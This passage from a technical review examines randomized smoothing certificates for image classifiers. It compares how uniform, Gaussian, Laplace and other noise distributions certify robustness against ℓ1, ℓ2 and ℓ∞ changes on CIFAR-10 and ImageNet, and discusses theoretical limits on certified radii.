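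The order reverses for large majorities, as in the earlier table for a standard deviation of 0.5. With a standard deviation of 1, the ℓ1 radii for uniform, Gaussian and Laplace noise are about 0.35, 0.25 and 0.16 at ρ = 0.6, but 1.70, 2.33 and 2.77 at ρ = 0.99. Gaussian noise gives the largest radius only when ρ is between about 0.93 and 0.95.

So the formulas alone do not imply that uniform noise certifies more images. If every test image had a ρ of 0.99 under every kind of noise, uniform noise would certify the smallest radius at this noise level. But since the noise level can be changed, it makes more sense to start from a target radius r and compare how large a majority each kind of noise needs to certify it.

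| r as a multiple of σ | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Gaussian | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Laplace | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

Uniform noise needs the smallest majority as long as σ is at least about two thirds of the target radius. The best σ met this condition when Levine and Feizi repeated the uniform experiments on CIFAR-10 with ordinary training. It was between 0.8 and 1.2 times the radius at all eight radii they list.

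The number of images that reach the required majority depends on the network and the images, so finding it takes an experiment.

### The measured lead

Yang and colleagues trained a separate network for each noise type and σ, on images with that noise added. They certified with 100,000 noisy copies per image and α = 0.001, and took the best σ at each radius. Their baseline was the Laplace noise results that Teng, Lee and Yuan published in 2019. Yang and colleagues matched those results when they trained Laplace networks the same way as the uniform ones. The table gives certified accuracy in percent.

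| ℓ1 radius | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Laplace | 61 | 39 | 24 | 16 | 7 | 3 |
| CIFAR-10, uniform | 70 | 59 | 51 | 43 | 27 | 18 |
| ImageNet, Laplace | 48 | 40 | 31 | 26 | 19 | 14 |
| ImageNet, uniform | 55 | 49 | 46 | 42 | 33 | 25 |

Yang and colleagues describe uniform noise as significantly better than Gaussian noise, but they plot the Gaussian results without giving the numbers. The 2019 ℓ2 results of Cohen and colleagues give an idea of them, because Gaussian noise certifies the same radius for ℓ1 and ℓ2 changes. Their certified accuracy at radius 1.0 was 22% on CIFAR-10 and 37% on ImageNet. The comparison is rough because Cohen's group used a different network for CIFAR-10 and tried no σ above 1. Even so, uniform noise's lead on ImageNet is large, at 12 points for radius 1.0 and 23 points for radius 2.0.

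Levine and Feizi reproduced the uniform results while proposing a rival scheme. They measured 58.43% certified accuracy at radius 1.0 on CIFAR-10, and all their figures were within 1.5 points of the originals. They credit the uniform certificate to Lee and colleagues (2019), who had published it without experiments.

Part of the lead that Yang and colleagues report for uniform noise comes from better training. They claim an advantage of more than 30 points on CIFAR-10 for radii of 1.5 and above, but that figure includes gains from methods used for the uniform networks, such as stability training (which penalizes a network when its outputs on the clean and the noisy image differ) and extra images. With the same training for both kinds of noise, the lead is 27 points at radius 1.5 and 15 points at 4.0.

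The main text also describes the range of noise levels as the same for all distributions, but according to the appendix, σ went up to 1.5 for most of them and up to 3.5 for those with cubic level sets. Uniform noise needs the wider range to certify large radii, because its certified radius can never exceed λ, which is 2.6 at σ = 1.5. The comparison at radius 1.0 is still fair, because the best σ for uniform noise in the rerun was 1.0, which is within the common range. From radius 1.5 on, the best σ was 1.75 or more. Laplace and Gaussian noise were not tested at those levels, so the comparison at those radii may favor uniform noise.

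Yang and colleagues also tested the prediction about shape experimentally. Exponential and power-law densities with cubic level sets performed as well as uniform noise after tuning, but no better. Densities with other level sets, including independent Pareto noise and an exponential density with diamond-shaped level sets, performed worse.

The cubic densities performed about equally because their radius formulas are nearly the same. On CIFAR-10, the radius is 3.462σ(ρ − ½) for the density proportional to exp(−‖x‖∞/λ) and 3.464σ(ρ − ½) for uniform noise. In thousands of dimensions, nearly all the noise vectors from both distributions lie close to the surface of the same cube. The exponential density has a longer tail, and its radius has no upper limit as ρ approaches 1, but even if all 100,000 votes agree, the two radii differ by less than 0.1%.

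### Why networks do better under uniform noise

Yang and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with simpler networks to find out where the lead came from. A fully connected network treats an image as a list of numbers, with no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours. At any given σ, its accuracy on unaltered images was the same for all three kinds of noise. Uniform noise still certified more images, but by a smaller margin, which is probably the part of the lead due to the formula.

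With AlexNet, an early convolutional network (one that processes small patches of neighbouring pixels), accuracy was much higher under uniform noise than under the other two. The difference was even larger with the Wide ResNet used for the CIFAR-10 figures above. Yang and colleagues conclude that uniform noise does better partly because it gives a larger radius for the same ρ, but much more because the classifier trains better under it.

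Published accuracies show roughly how large this effect is. At σ = 1, Levine and Feizi's uniform-noise network classified 79% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, while Cohen and colleagues' Gaussian-noise network classified 47% correctly. The networks were different, but that is unlikely to account for a 32-point gap.

Comparing the noises at equal accuracy also shows that part of uniform noise's advantage comes from the formula for the radius. Yang and colleagues plotted certified accuracy at a radius of 0.25 against training accuracy. Uniform noise was ahead of the other two at every training accuracy except those very close to 1, roughly where one would expect the order of the radii to reverse.

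Yang and colleagues also ran a test with a fixed rotation of the 3,072-dimensional space of images, which mixes all the pixel values together. Rotating only the noise eliminated uniform noise's advantage in plain accuracy, while rotating only the images reduced it. The researchers attribute the advantage to a "synergy" between the network, the images and the noise, but don't explain what it consists of.

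A plausible explanation is that uniform noise has sharp edges. Suppose 25 neighbouring pixels have the same true value, and a network has to estimate it from their noisy values. Under Gaussian noise with σ = 1, the best estimate is the average, which has a typical error of 0.20. Under uniform noise, the network can take the midpoint between the largest and smallest noisy values, because every noisy value is within λ of the true one. This has a typical error of 0.09, which falls faster than the Gaussian error as the patch grows. Under Laplace noise, the median has a smaller error than the average, but by a factor of at most about 1.4.

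This conjecture fits the rotation tests. Each pixel of rotated noise mixes thousands of independent values, so the noise is nearly Gaussian and has no edges left to exploit. Rotating the images leaves the noise's edges intact but destroys the similarity between neighbouring pixels. The conjecture would also explain why the fully connected network gained nothing in accuracy, if such a network fails to learn which pixels to compare.

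Levine and Feizi found that uniform noise has its own weakness at high noise levels. If λ is above ½, any noisy value between 1 − λ and λ is equally likely for every possible pixel value, so it carries no information about the image. These make up 71% of the noisy values at σ = 1 and 92% at σ = 3.5, and the base classifier has to learn to ignore them. Levine and Feizi's splitting noise replaces this whole range with a single value, and it outperformed uniform noise on both datasets.

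## Does any other noise beat the Gaussian against ℓ2 changes?

Probably no other noise beats the Gaussian against ℓ2 changes. Zhang and colleagues reported that a modified Gaussian raised certified accuracy by one to three points, but Yang and colleagues found no gain when they tested the same family of noise and trained a network for each version. Later work gets larger radii by measuring more about the base classifier than ρ, but so far it has not clearly outperformed Gaussian smoothing with good training.

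### The thin shell

The density of Gaussian noise is highest at its centre, so one might expect many noisy copies to lie close to the original image. In high dimensions almost none do, because there is far more room at a distance from the centre than near it. With d features, the length r of a noise vector has a density proportional to

r^(d−1)·exp(−r²/(2σ²)),

which has a sharp peak near σ√d. For a CIFAR-10 image and σ = 0.5, the typical length is 27.7 and its standard deviation is only 0.35. The noisy copies therefore lie in a thin shell around the image, a bit like the film of a soap bubble.

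Zhang and colleagues argue that this makes the Gaussian a poor choice even against ℓ2 changes. They think noise vectors should be short, so that the base classifier still recognizes the image, but should also vary in length, so that the old and new noise clouds overlap well after a shift. Lowering σ shortens the vectors but also thins the shell. With 100 features, for example, halving σ from 1 to 0.5 reduces the typical length from about 10 to 5 and the standard deviation of the length from about 0.7 to 0.35.

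Their remedy is noise with a density proportional to

‖z‖^(−k)·exp(−‖z‖²/(2σ²)),

where ‖z‖ is the ℓ2 size of the noise vector z. The new factor cancels part of r^(d−1) and leaves r^(d−1−k), so the length has the same distribution as that of Gaussian noise with only d − k features. In the example, k = 75 also brings the typical length down to 5, but the standard deviation stays at 0.7.

There is no formula for the certified radius under this noise, so Zhang and colleagues estimate the integral in their dual formulation from random samples, allowing for sampling error. All directions are equivalent under spherical noise, so they only need to check a shift along one axis.

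### A small reported gain

Zhang and colleagues took the networks that Cohen and colleagues had trained on images with Gaussian noise and, without further training, certified them under the new noise with 100,000 samples. They set k to 500 on CIFAR-10 and 50,000 on ImageNet, and raised σ so that the typical length of the noise vectors matched that of the Gaussian noise used in training. The table gives certified accuracy in percent, using the best network at each radius.

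| ℓ2 radius | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Gaussian | 60 | 43 | 34 | 23 | 14 | 10 |
| CIFAR-10, k = 500 | 61 | 46 | 37 | 25 | 16 | 11 |
| ImageNet, Gaussian | – | 49 | – | 37 | 29 | 19 |
| ImageNet, k = 50,000 | – | 50 | – | 39 | 31 | 21 |

They also varied k on CIFAR-10. With k = 100 the results were almost the same as for the Gaussian. With k = 2,000, certified accuracy fell to 56% at radius 0.25 but rose to 12% at radius 2.0.

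They modified Laplace noise in the same way for ℓ1 changes, using a density proportional to ‖z‖₁^(−k)·exp(−‖z‖₁/b), and again reused existing networks. Certified accuracy at radius 1.0 rose from 30% to 34% on CIFAR-10 and from 41% to 42% on ImageNet. Yang and colleagues got better results with uniform noise on both datasets, although they trained their own networks. The success of uniform noise weakens the thin-shell argument, because uniform noise also lies in a shell, which is thinner than the Gaussian or Laplace shell at equal σ.

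### No gain after retraining

Yang and colleagues tested three families of spherical noise against ℓ2 changes on CIFAR-10: uniform noise in a ball, power-law noise (which has a heavier tail than the Gaussian), and exponential noise with a density proportional to ‖z‖^(−j)·exp(−‖z‖²/λ). The exponential noise is the same as Zhang and colleagues' noise, in different notation. Yang and colleagues trained separate networks for each kind of noise, as in their ℓ1 experiments. After tuning, the exponential and power-law noise matched the Gaussian, but none of the three surpassed it. They plot these results without giving the numbers.

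Yang and colleagues also compared the certified radii at equal ρ and equal σ. Adding a peak at the centre with the factor ‖z‖^(−k) only made the radii smaller. They found "no evidence" for what they call the soap-bubble hypothesis.

The Wulff crystal for ℓ2 changes is a ball, and the Gaussian's level sets are already spheres, so the theorem gives no reason to replace the Gaussian. Near ρ = ½, the ball and the Gaussian certify nearly the same ℓ2 radius at equal σ, and for larger majorities the ball certifies a smaller one. In high dimensions, Yang and colleagues' formula for the ball is close to 2σΦ⁻¹(¼ + ρ/2), which gives the following ℓ2 radii for σ = 0.5.

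| ρ | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.13 | 0.34 | 0.64 | 1.16 |
| Uniform in a ball | 0.13 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.66 |

Like the cube, the ball has a hard edge, which limits the radius it can certify for large majorities. The cube makes up for this with higher accuracy, but the ball doesn't, because in thousands of dimensions the values it adds to any one pixel follow a nearly perfect bell curve. For the network, the noisy images are effectively the same as under Gaussian noise.

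### What could explain the disagreement

The most obvious difference between the two studies, how the networks were trained, is unlikely to explain why only Zhang and colleagues found a gain. They reused networks trained on Gaussian noise, while Yang and colleagues trained a network for each noise. When Yang and colleagues tested their networks on other noises at σ = 0.5, each network was most accurate under the noise it was trained on. If anything, reusing the Gaussian networks should therefore have put the new noise at a disadvantage.

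The thin-shell argument doesn't explain the gain either. Zhang and colleagues raised σ (by 9% for CIFAR-10) to keep the typical length of the noise the same, so the noisy copies were no closer to the original image than under Gaussian noise. With the σ = 0.5 network, the shell stayed at a distance of 27.7, and the standard deviation of the length rose from 0.35 to 0.39.

These two kinds of noise are nearly the same. Their directions have the same distribution, and the distributions of their lengths overlap so much that ρ can differ by at most about 0.04 for any base classifier. The difference should be much smaller for a real network, whose accuracy changes gradually with the strength of the noise. The likelihood ratio between the shifted and the original noise is also almost unchanged, so the radius for a given ρ should be practically the same as with Gaussian noise. We would therefore expect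 the two to tie on CIFAR-10, as Yang and colleagues found.

The remaining possible explanations for the gain are the choice of k and chance. In the CIFAR-10 comparison of five values of k, k = 500 was best or joint best at seven of the nine radii, so some of the gain may come from choosing the best setting. The figures are whole percentages without error bars, which makes chance harder to rule out. But the gain appears at every radius and on both datasets, so these explanations are not fully satisfying. The result of Yang and colleagues still deserves more weight, because it agrees with the calculation and comes from the more thorough experiment.

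### Measuring the vote under a second distribution

Yang and colleagues proved that no smoothing scheme that uses only ρ can certify useful ℓ2 radii that grow with the number of features. Doing better requires more information about the base classifier.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing*, measure the vote a second time under different noise. The smoothed classifier stays the same, and the second vote is used only to improve the proof. The usual certificate has to hold for every base classifier with the measured vote share ρ, while the double-sampling certificate has to hold only for those that also produce the second vote share.

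The earlier example with four possible noisy copies shows how this helps. The copies A, B, C and D had probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 before the shift, and 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2 after it. For ρ = 0.75 there was no guarantee, because the losing probability could rise from 0.25 to 0.525. Suppose a second vote covers only A and B, in their original proportions, and the winning class gets half of it. Then the losing region can contain only half of the original probability of A and B, which is 0.15, and the other 0.10 must come from C and D. The worst choice is now all of A, a quarter of B and a third of C. Its probability after the shift is about 0.44, which is below ½, so the answer cannot change.

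For real images the procedure is as follows.

1. Run the base classifier on 50,000 copies with the main noise and on 50,000 copies with the second noise.
2. Compute a confidence interval for each vote share. Each interval may fail with probability 0.0005, so the total failure probability is the usual 0.001.
3. Choose a candidate radius r, and find the pair of vote shares within the intervals that is worst for the guarantee.
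4. Find the base classifier that fits both vote shares and gives the winning class the fewest votes after a shift of size r.
5. If the winner still has more than half of the votes, try a larger r, otherwise a smaller one.

The fourth step is again an optimization over all functions with values between 0 and 1, but with two constraints instead of one. Its dual problem has two multipliers, λ₁ and λ₂. Write p for the density of the main noise and q for that of the second. The worst base classifier returns the winning class at exactly those points z where

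p(z − δ) < λ₁p(z) + λ₂q(z).

With λ₂ = 0, this is the likelihood-ratio cutoff from the Neyman–Pearson lemma. The second term moves the boundary so that the classifier also matches the second vote. Li and colleagues prove that the dual problem has the same solution as the original, so if a class needs more than half the vote to win, the certificate is as tight as the two measurements allow.

Finding the multipliers is fairly quick if the second noise is a truncated copy of the main noise. The second vote share then depends only on a weighted sum of λ₁ and λ₂. One binary search finds this sum and another finds λ₁. Because both kinds of noise are spherical, the probabilities are one-dimensional integrals. The program rounds its results so that numerical errors can only make the radius smaller.

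### When the radius grows with the number of features

In principle, one additional vote can be enough to find the smoothed classifier's true radius. If there are two classes, and the second noise covers exactly the region where the base classifier returns one of them, the two votes together determine that region. Nobody knows how to construct such noise for a neural network, so Li and colleagues also study a weaker condition.

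Take a ball around the image that contains some fixed share of the Gaussian noise cloud, such as half. The condition is that the base classifier returns the correct class everywhere in this ball, except on a set of probability zero. Li and colleagues prove that, for sufficiently large d, double sampling then certifies an ℓ2 radius of at least

R = 0.02σ√d.

For ImageNet, with about 150,000 features, this would be 7.8σ, about twice the ceiling of 3.8σ that 100,000 samples impose on the ordinary certificate.

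This works because the worst-case classifier in the Gaussian proof has a flat boundary. For σ = 0.5 on ImageNet, that boundary is at most a few units from the image, while half of the noise samples fall within a ball of radius about 194 centered on the image. The boundary therefore cuts through the ball. A base classifier that is correct throughout the ball cannot have such a boundary, so a vote inside the ball can rule it out.

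The proof uses the noise of Zhang and colleagues, but with k only slightly below d. In the experiments, k was d − 12 for CIFAR-10 and d − 8 for ImageNet. The length of the noise vectors then varies by about 20 to 25%, instead of 1% or less, so they no longer lie in a thin shell. Li and colleagues prove that no certification method can reach a radius proportional to √d with ordinary Gaussian noise, so changing the noise is necessary. A shift of that size would move nearly all the noisy copies out of the original shell, and votes inside it give no information about the region outside. The thin shell therefore matters here, although it didn't in the experiments with ρ alone.

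The condition is strong, because a network can be correct on nearly all noisy copies in the ball and still have small regions of error, and adversarial examples suggest that they exist. Li and colleagues tested a network by Salman and colleagues on 100 ImageNet images and found that the condition may hold for a considerable share of them. But sampling can never confirm it exactly. Even if all 50,000 votes in the ball agree, the losing share could still be about 0.00015. In their simulations, this uncertainty quickly suppressed the radius's growth with √d, though the radius remained larger than with ρ alone.

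### Measured gains and costs

Li and colleagues certified 1,000 test images each from MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They trained the networks on the modified noise and compared double sampling with the certificate that uses only ρ, using 100,000 votes for each. Double sampling was better at nearly every radius. With plain training on noisy images, certified accuracy at radius 2.0 rose from 25.5% to 34.1% on MNIST, from 4.1% to 6.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 13.7% to 18.7% on ImageNet.

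All of these figures are for the modified noise. The table adds Cohen and colleagues' 2019 ImageNet results for ordinary Gaussian noise, which also used plain training and the same number of votes.

| ℓ2 radius | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, ρ only | 49 | 37 | 19 | 12 |
| Modified noise, ρ only | 47.0 | 33.2 | 13.7 | 3.6 |
| Modified noise, double sampling | 48.4 | 35.3 | 18.7 | 5.7 |

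The comparison is rough because the networks differ, but it suggests that changing the noise loses more accuracy than the second vote recovers. Li and colleagues similarly say that ordinary Gaussian smoothing with strong training and the standard certificate does as well as their method or slightly better.

They hope that training methods designed for double sampling will change this. In one test, they took an ImageNet network trained on ordinary Gaussian noise and certified it under the modified noise. Double sampling gave roughly twice the radius of the certificate that uses only ρ. The gain shrank when they trained networks on the modified noise, because this helped the certificate that uses only ρ more. Other training might favour double sampling, but the experiment doesn't show that such training would beat the Gaussian.

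The method needs no additional runs of the base classifier because it divides the usual 100,000 votes between the two kinds of noise, but this makes each vote share less certain. With Gaussian noise and ρ alone, halving the votes and the permitted failure probability would lower the maximum certified radius from 3.8σ to 3.6σ. The method also requires choosing a second noise. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, a weaker version of the main noise worked better than a truncated one, while for ImageNet Li and colleagues used truncated noise.

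### Changing the exponent

Shu, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of Exponential Gaussian Distribution on (Double Sampling) Randomized Smoothing*, replaced the exponent 2 in the Gaussian formula with an arbitrary positive number η, giving a density proportional to exp(−‖z‖^η/(2s^η)). They set the scale s so that the mean squared length of the noise stays the same. The noise has a heavy tail when η is small and a sharper edge when η is large.

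If the certificate uses only ρ, the exponent makes almost no difference. In high dimensions the length again concentrates around σ√d, and Shu and colleagues use this to derive an approximate relation between ρ and the certified radius R:

ρ = Ψ(½ + R/(2σ√d)).

Here Ψ is the cumulative distribution function of the beta distribution with both parameters equal to (d − 1)/2, which has a narrow peak around ½. The relation does not depend on the exponent η, and certified accuracy hardly changed with η in the experiments. As d grows, the relation approaches ρ = Φ(R/σ), the Gaussian formula of Cohen and colleagues.

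The derivation assumes that d is much larger than η. This matters because the noise approaches a uniform distribution in a ball as η goes to infinity, and that distribution gives smaller certified radii for large majorities. Where the assumption holds, the derivation gives a theoretical reason for the tie that Yang and colleagues found between Gaussian and exponential noise.

The exponent η matters more with double sampling. Shu and colleagues combined this exponent with the factor ‖z‖^(−k), so the main noise had both a peak at the centre and an adjustable tail. A smaller η gives a larger guaranteed radius if the base classifier makes no errors in the ball around the image, but a larger η was better in simulations where it did make errors there. The paper reports that on ImageNet the best choice raised certified accuracy by up to 6.4% compared with the original double sampling. That baseline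 was not ordinary Gaussian smoothing, so this figure alone does not show that the modified noise beats the Gaussian.

### Gradients and other information

Another way to learn more about the base classifier is to measure how fast ρ changes as the input moves. With Gaussian noise, this rate is highest when the boundary is flat, where it equals φ(Φ⁻¹(ρ))/σ and φ is the standard normal density. For σ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.9, ρ can fall by at most 0.35 per unit of ℓ2 distance at the original input. If the measured rate is below this maximum, the base classifier cannot have the worst-case flat boundary, so the certified radius is larger.

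The same noisy copies can be used for both measurements, because the gradient of ρ is the average of all the noise vectors, counting those that didn't lead to a vote for the winning class as zero, divided by σ². Mohapatra et al. and Levine et al. published gradient-based certificates in 2020. According to Li et al., the improvement is relatively marginal and requires many samples. With the usual 100,000, they found no visible advantage over the standard certificate against ℓ2 changes.

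Knowing how the base classifier works can also help. Lee and colleagues, for instance, used the structure of decision trees to improve certificates against ℓ0 changes. But such certificates apply only to particular kinds of models, while the standard one works for any network because it uses only the votes.

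## Why has no noise distribution certified large ℓ∞ changes?

An attacker limited in ℓ∞ size can change every feature at once. In an image with thousands of pixel values, many tiny changes add up to a large shift, while the random noise in those values mostly cancels out. Three papers from 2020 proved that unless the noise grows with the number of features d, the certified ℓ∞ radius shrinks about as fast as 1/√d. Gaussian noise already achieves this rate, so other noise can improve the radius by at most a constant factor.

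### The converted Gaussian radius

An ℓ2 radius R guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only R/√d, because a change of r in each of the d features has an ℓ2 size of r√d. The value of √d is about 55 for CIFAR-10 and 388 for ImageNet (d = 150,528). The table gives the converted radii in steps of 1/255, with the ImageNet accuracies that Cohen and colleagues certified in 2019.

| ℓ2 radius | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
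|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ radius on CIFAR-10 | 2.3 | 4.6 | 9.2 | 13.8 |
| ℓ∞ radius on ImageNet | 0.33 | 0.66 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| Certified accuracy on ImageNet, % | 49 | 37 | 19 | 12 |

Much of the research on adversarial images considers ℓ∞ changes of 8/255 or 16/255. Certifying 8/255 requires an ℓ2 radius of 1.7 on CIFAR-10 and 12.2 on ImageNet. Since 100,000 samples cannot certify a radius above 3.8σ, the ImageNet certificate would need a σ of at least 3.2, more than three times the range of pixel values.

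Zhang and colleagues proved that with Gaussian noise, certifying an ℓ∞ radius r from ρ alone is equivalent to certifying an ℓ2 radius of r√d, so converting the ℓ2 certificate to an ℓ∞ one loses nothing. This is because Gaussian noise is the same in all directions, so the attacker's worst change can lie along a diagonal, where every feature moves by r.

At very small ℓ∞ radii, Gaussian smoothing was still the best certified defence of its time. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) trained a CIFAR-10 network with σ = 0.12 and TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalizes differences between the network's outputs on original and attacked images. The network certified 62.6% of the test images at 2/255. Earlier smoothed networks by Salman and colleagues reached 60.8%, and the best of five defences without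 smoothing reached 54.0%. This ℓ∞ radius corresponds to an ℓ2 radius of 0.435, just below the sampling ceiling of 0.46, so every certified image needed a ρ of at least 0.9998.

### Independent noise averages out

Cohen and colleagues suspected that other noise distributions would give similar guarantees for other norms. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) showed that smoothing can certify only small ℓ∞ changes if each feature gets independent noise from the same symmetric distribution.

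Their proof needs only one base classifier, which uses the sum of all pixel values, a measure of the image's overall brightness. If an attacker raises every value by r, the sum rises by dr. The noise in the sum has a standard deviation of σ√d, because independent noise values partly cancel. A change of r = σ/√d therefore shifts the sum by one standard deviation. A certificate based on ρ must hold for this classifier too.

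Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity can stray far from its mean, turns this into a bound. With two classes, no certificate can exceed

r = σ/√(2d(1 − ρ)).

This bound is 1.7 times the Gaussian radius at ρ = 0.9 and 3.0 times at ρ = 0.99. At ρ = 0.99993, the highest value that 100,000 votes can establish, it is 22 times as large. Kumar and colleagues also give a tighter bound for near-unanimous votes under generalized Gaussian noise, whose density is proportional to exp(−(|z|/b)^q) with q of at least 1. Laplace noise has q = 1, and uniform noise is the limit for large q. The tighter bound is only about 3.2 times the Gaussian radius at ρ = 0.99993.

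In practice, even these factors are mostly unattainable. The sum of thousands of independent noise values is nearly Gaussian unless their distribution has very heavy tails. When the sum is nearly Gaussian, an attacker can flip the brightness classifier's prediction with a change of about σΦ⁻¹(ρ)/√d, which is the Gaussian radius. So at equal σ and ρ, Laplace noise cannot certify a noticeably larger radius than Gaussian noise on images.

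Uniform noise certifies much smaller ℓ∞ changes than Gaussian noise. When every feature moves by r, the shifted noise cube overlaps a fraction (1 − r/(2λ))^d of the original, which shrinks exponentially as d grows. Kumar and colleagues derive a limit of 2√3σ/d on the ℓ∞ radius, however large ρ is. For CIFAR-10 and σ = 1, that limit is 0.29/255, while Gaussian noise with ρ = 0.9 certifies 5.9/255.

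They also give a limit of 2b/d for noise that is uniform in an ℓ1 ball of radius b, and describe it as an even worse dependence on d. That comparison is misleading, because with b fixed, the noise in each pixel shrinks as d grows. In terms of σ, the limit is about √2σ for any large d, so it doesn't show how the ℓ∞ radius changes with d.

### How much noise a certificate needs

Blum and colleagues' theorem covers any additive noise, including noise whose features depend on each other. They prove in five steps that the noise must be strong if, for every base classifier, a lead over the runner-up of more than a share δ of the votes guarantees that the answer is safe against ℓ∞ changes of size r.

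1. Shifting the noise by any allowed change must leave its distribution nearly the same, with a total variation distance of at most δ. Otherwise some base classifier would have a lead of more than δ and lose it.
2. In one dimension, if a shift by a distance t changes the distribution by at most δ, no interval of length t can contain more than a share δ of the noise. For small δ, the noise therefore has to spread over a range much wider than t.
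3. There are at least d/2 mutually perpendicular directions in which the attacker can move by r√(d/2) or more, by changing at least half of the features by r, some up and some down. The noise has to be spread out in all of these directions.
4. By the Pythagorean theorem, the spreads add up. The average variance per feature must be at least r²d(1 − δ)/(800δ²).
5. The same argument applies to the features that remain after removing the noisiest one. Repeating this shows that 99% of the features need a variance of this order.

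The required variance grows in proportion to d, so for large enough images the noise must drown out the content. But the constants are loose, and Blum and colleagues say they did not try to optimize them. For r = 8/255 and a lead of half the votes, the bound requires a σ of at least 0.61 on ImageNet and 0.09 on CIFAR-10, while Gaussian noise needs 18 and 2.6, about 30 times as much. The theorem gives the right growth with d, but for images of a given size it does not rule out a much better noise distribution.

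Blum and colleagues also conclude that independent noise would have to be heavy-tailed, which is too strong. Their appendix shows that Gaussian noise, which is not heavy-tailed, satisfies the condition on the total variation distance when σ = 4.5r√d/δ. The inequality they prove restricts the tail at only one unspecified value, and a wide enough Gaussian can satisfy it.

### Smoothing as an embedding

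Yang and colleagues proved the most general of the three results. It covers any scheme that assigns each input a distribution of altered copies, even if the distribution varies arbitrarily between inputs. They consider two classes and call a scheme useful if it meets two conditions.

- **Robustness:** if x and y are less than ε apart, and a base classifier returns a class with probability at least ½ + s on copies of x, then it returns this class with probability at least ½ on copies of y.
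- **Accuracy:** if x and y are at least 1 apart, there is some base classifier whose probability of returning a given class differs by at least t between copies of x and copies of y.

Without the accuracy condition, one could use noise so wide that the smoothed classifier returns the same class everywhere. For ℓ∞ changes, the theorem states that a useful scheme must have

ε ≤ K(s/t)^¼/√d,

where K is a constant that does not depend on d, provided that s is small enough compared with t. For ℓ1 and ℓ2 changes the same bound holds without the √d. Gaussian noise achieves the best possible dependence on d in all three cases.

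The proof treats the scheme as a map from each input to the distribution of its copies, and measures the distance between distributions by total variation. Robustness means that inputs less than ε apart map to distributions at most 2s apart, and accuracy means that inputs at least 1 apart map to distributions at least t apart. Known theorems about such maps then yield an embedding, which preserves all distances up to a factor called its distortion. Here the distortion is of order (s/t)^¼/ε, and the target space has nearly the same geometry as the ℓ1 norm.

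A property of norms called cotype rules out a low distortion. It describes how the length of a sum of vectors grows when each vector is given a random sign. In Euclidean space, d perpendicular vectors of length 1 always give a sum of length √d, and in the target space the sum has to grow at least this fast, up to a constant. But if d changes each alter a different feature by 1, their signed sum alters every feature by 1, so its ℓ∞ size is still 1. An embedding therefore has to distort distances by a factor of at least a constant times √d, and solving for ε gives the bound.

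### What the theorem leaves open

The restriction on s matters more than the theorem's wording suggests, because the proof requires s to be at most t/162 and t cannot exceed 1. The theorem therefore limits only the radius guaranteed by a majority of about 50.6% or less. The other two papers cover larger majorities, but only for additive noise that does not depend on the input.

The accuracy condition is quite demanding for the ℓ∞ norm, although Yang and colleagues call it very mild. Two images that differ in a single pixel value, 0 in one and 1 in the other, are a distance of 1 apart. The noise must therefore leave every pixel value partly visible, even though a classifier rarely needs any one of them. A scheme that discards fine detail violates the condition, so the theorem does not apply to it. Blum and colleagues suggest avoiding the limit in a similar way, by combining smoothing with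 principal component analysis or another dimensionality-reduction method.

The theorem also assumes that the certificate uses only class probabilities under the smoothing noise. Yang and colleagues leave open whether schemes designed for more than two classes could do better. Current certificates compare only the top two classes, so the limit applies to them.

### Image resolution

Blum and colleagues tested whether a larger number of pixels reduces the ℓ∞ radius. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 × 32 to 48 × 48 and 64 × 64 pixels and raised σ in proportion to √d, from 0.12 to 0.18 and 0.24. The curves of certified accuracy against ℓ∞ radius were similar for all three sizes. Blum and colleagues present this as support for their theorem, since the radius depends on σ/√d. But the result also means that a higher resolution does no harm if the image is merely enlarged, since a network can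 average neighbouring pixels.

Kumar and colleagues reduced the images to 16 × 16 and 8 × 8 pixels and kept the Gaussian noise at σ = 0.12. They measured the median certified radius for several ℓp norms, a family that includes ℓ1 and ℓ2 and approaches ℓ∞ as p grows. The radius increased with resolution even for p above 2, because the networks' accuracy under noise improved enough to outweigh the division by a larger power of d.

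They regard this case as artificial because real datasets have a high resolution when the task requires fine detail. At σ = 0.25, ρ for the median image was not substantially higher on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, so the certified radii for large p fell almost as fast as the conversion formula predicts, which for ℓ∞ would be by a factor of 7. Both experiments used images of modest size, but they suggest that the number of features matters only relative to the detail the task requires.

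### Noise of other shapes

Kumar and colleagues also trained a CIFAR-10 network for each of several generalized Gaussian distributions. They had no certificates for these distributions, so they put the measured ρ into their upper bounds and compared the results with actual Gaussian certificates. Even the largest certificates the bounds allowed were better by only a constant factor. The measured ρ depended on σ but hardly at all on the shape of the noise, so changing the shape did not help the network either.

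This seems to conflict with the much higher accuracy that Yang and colleagues found under uniform noise. One possible reason is that the 32-point gap between published accuracies was at σ = 1, a noise level at which Kumar and colleagues report no certificates because their networks failed on the median image. The advantage of uniform noise may also depend on its sharp edge, which generalized Gaussian noise with a finite q lacks. In any case, higher accuracy cannot make uniform noise certify large ℓ∞ changes, because its certified radius is at most 2√3σ/d even when the votes are unanimous.

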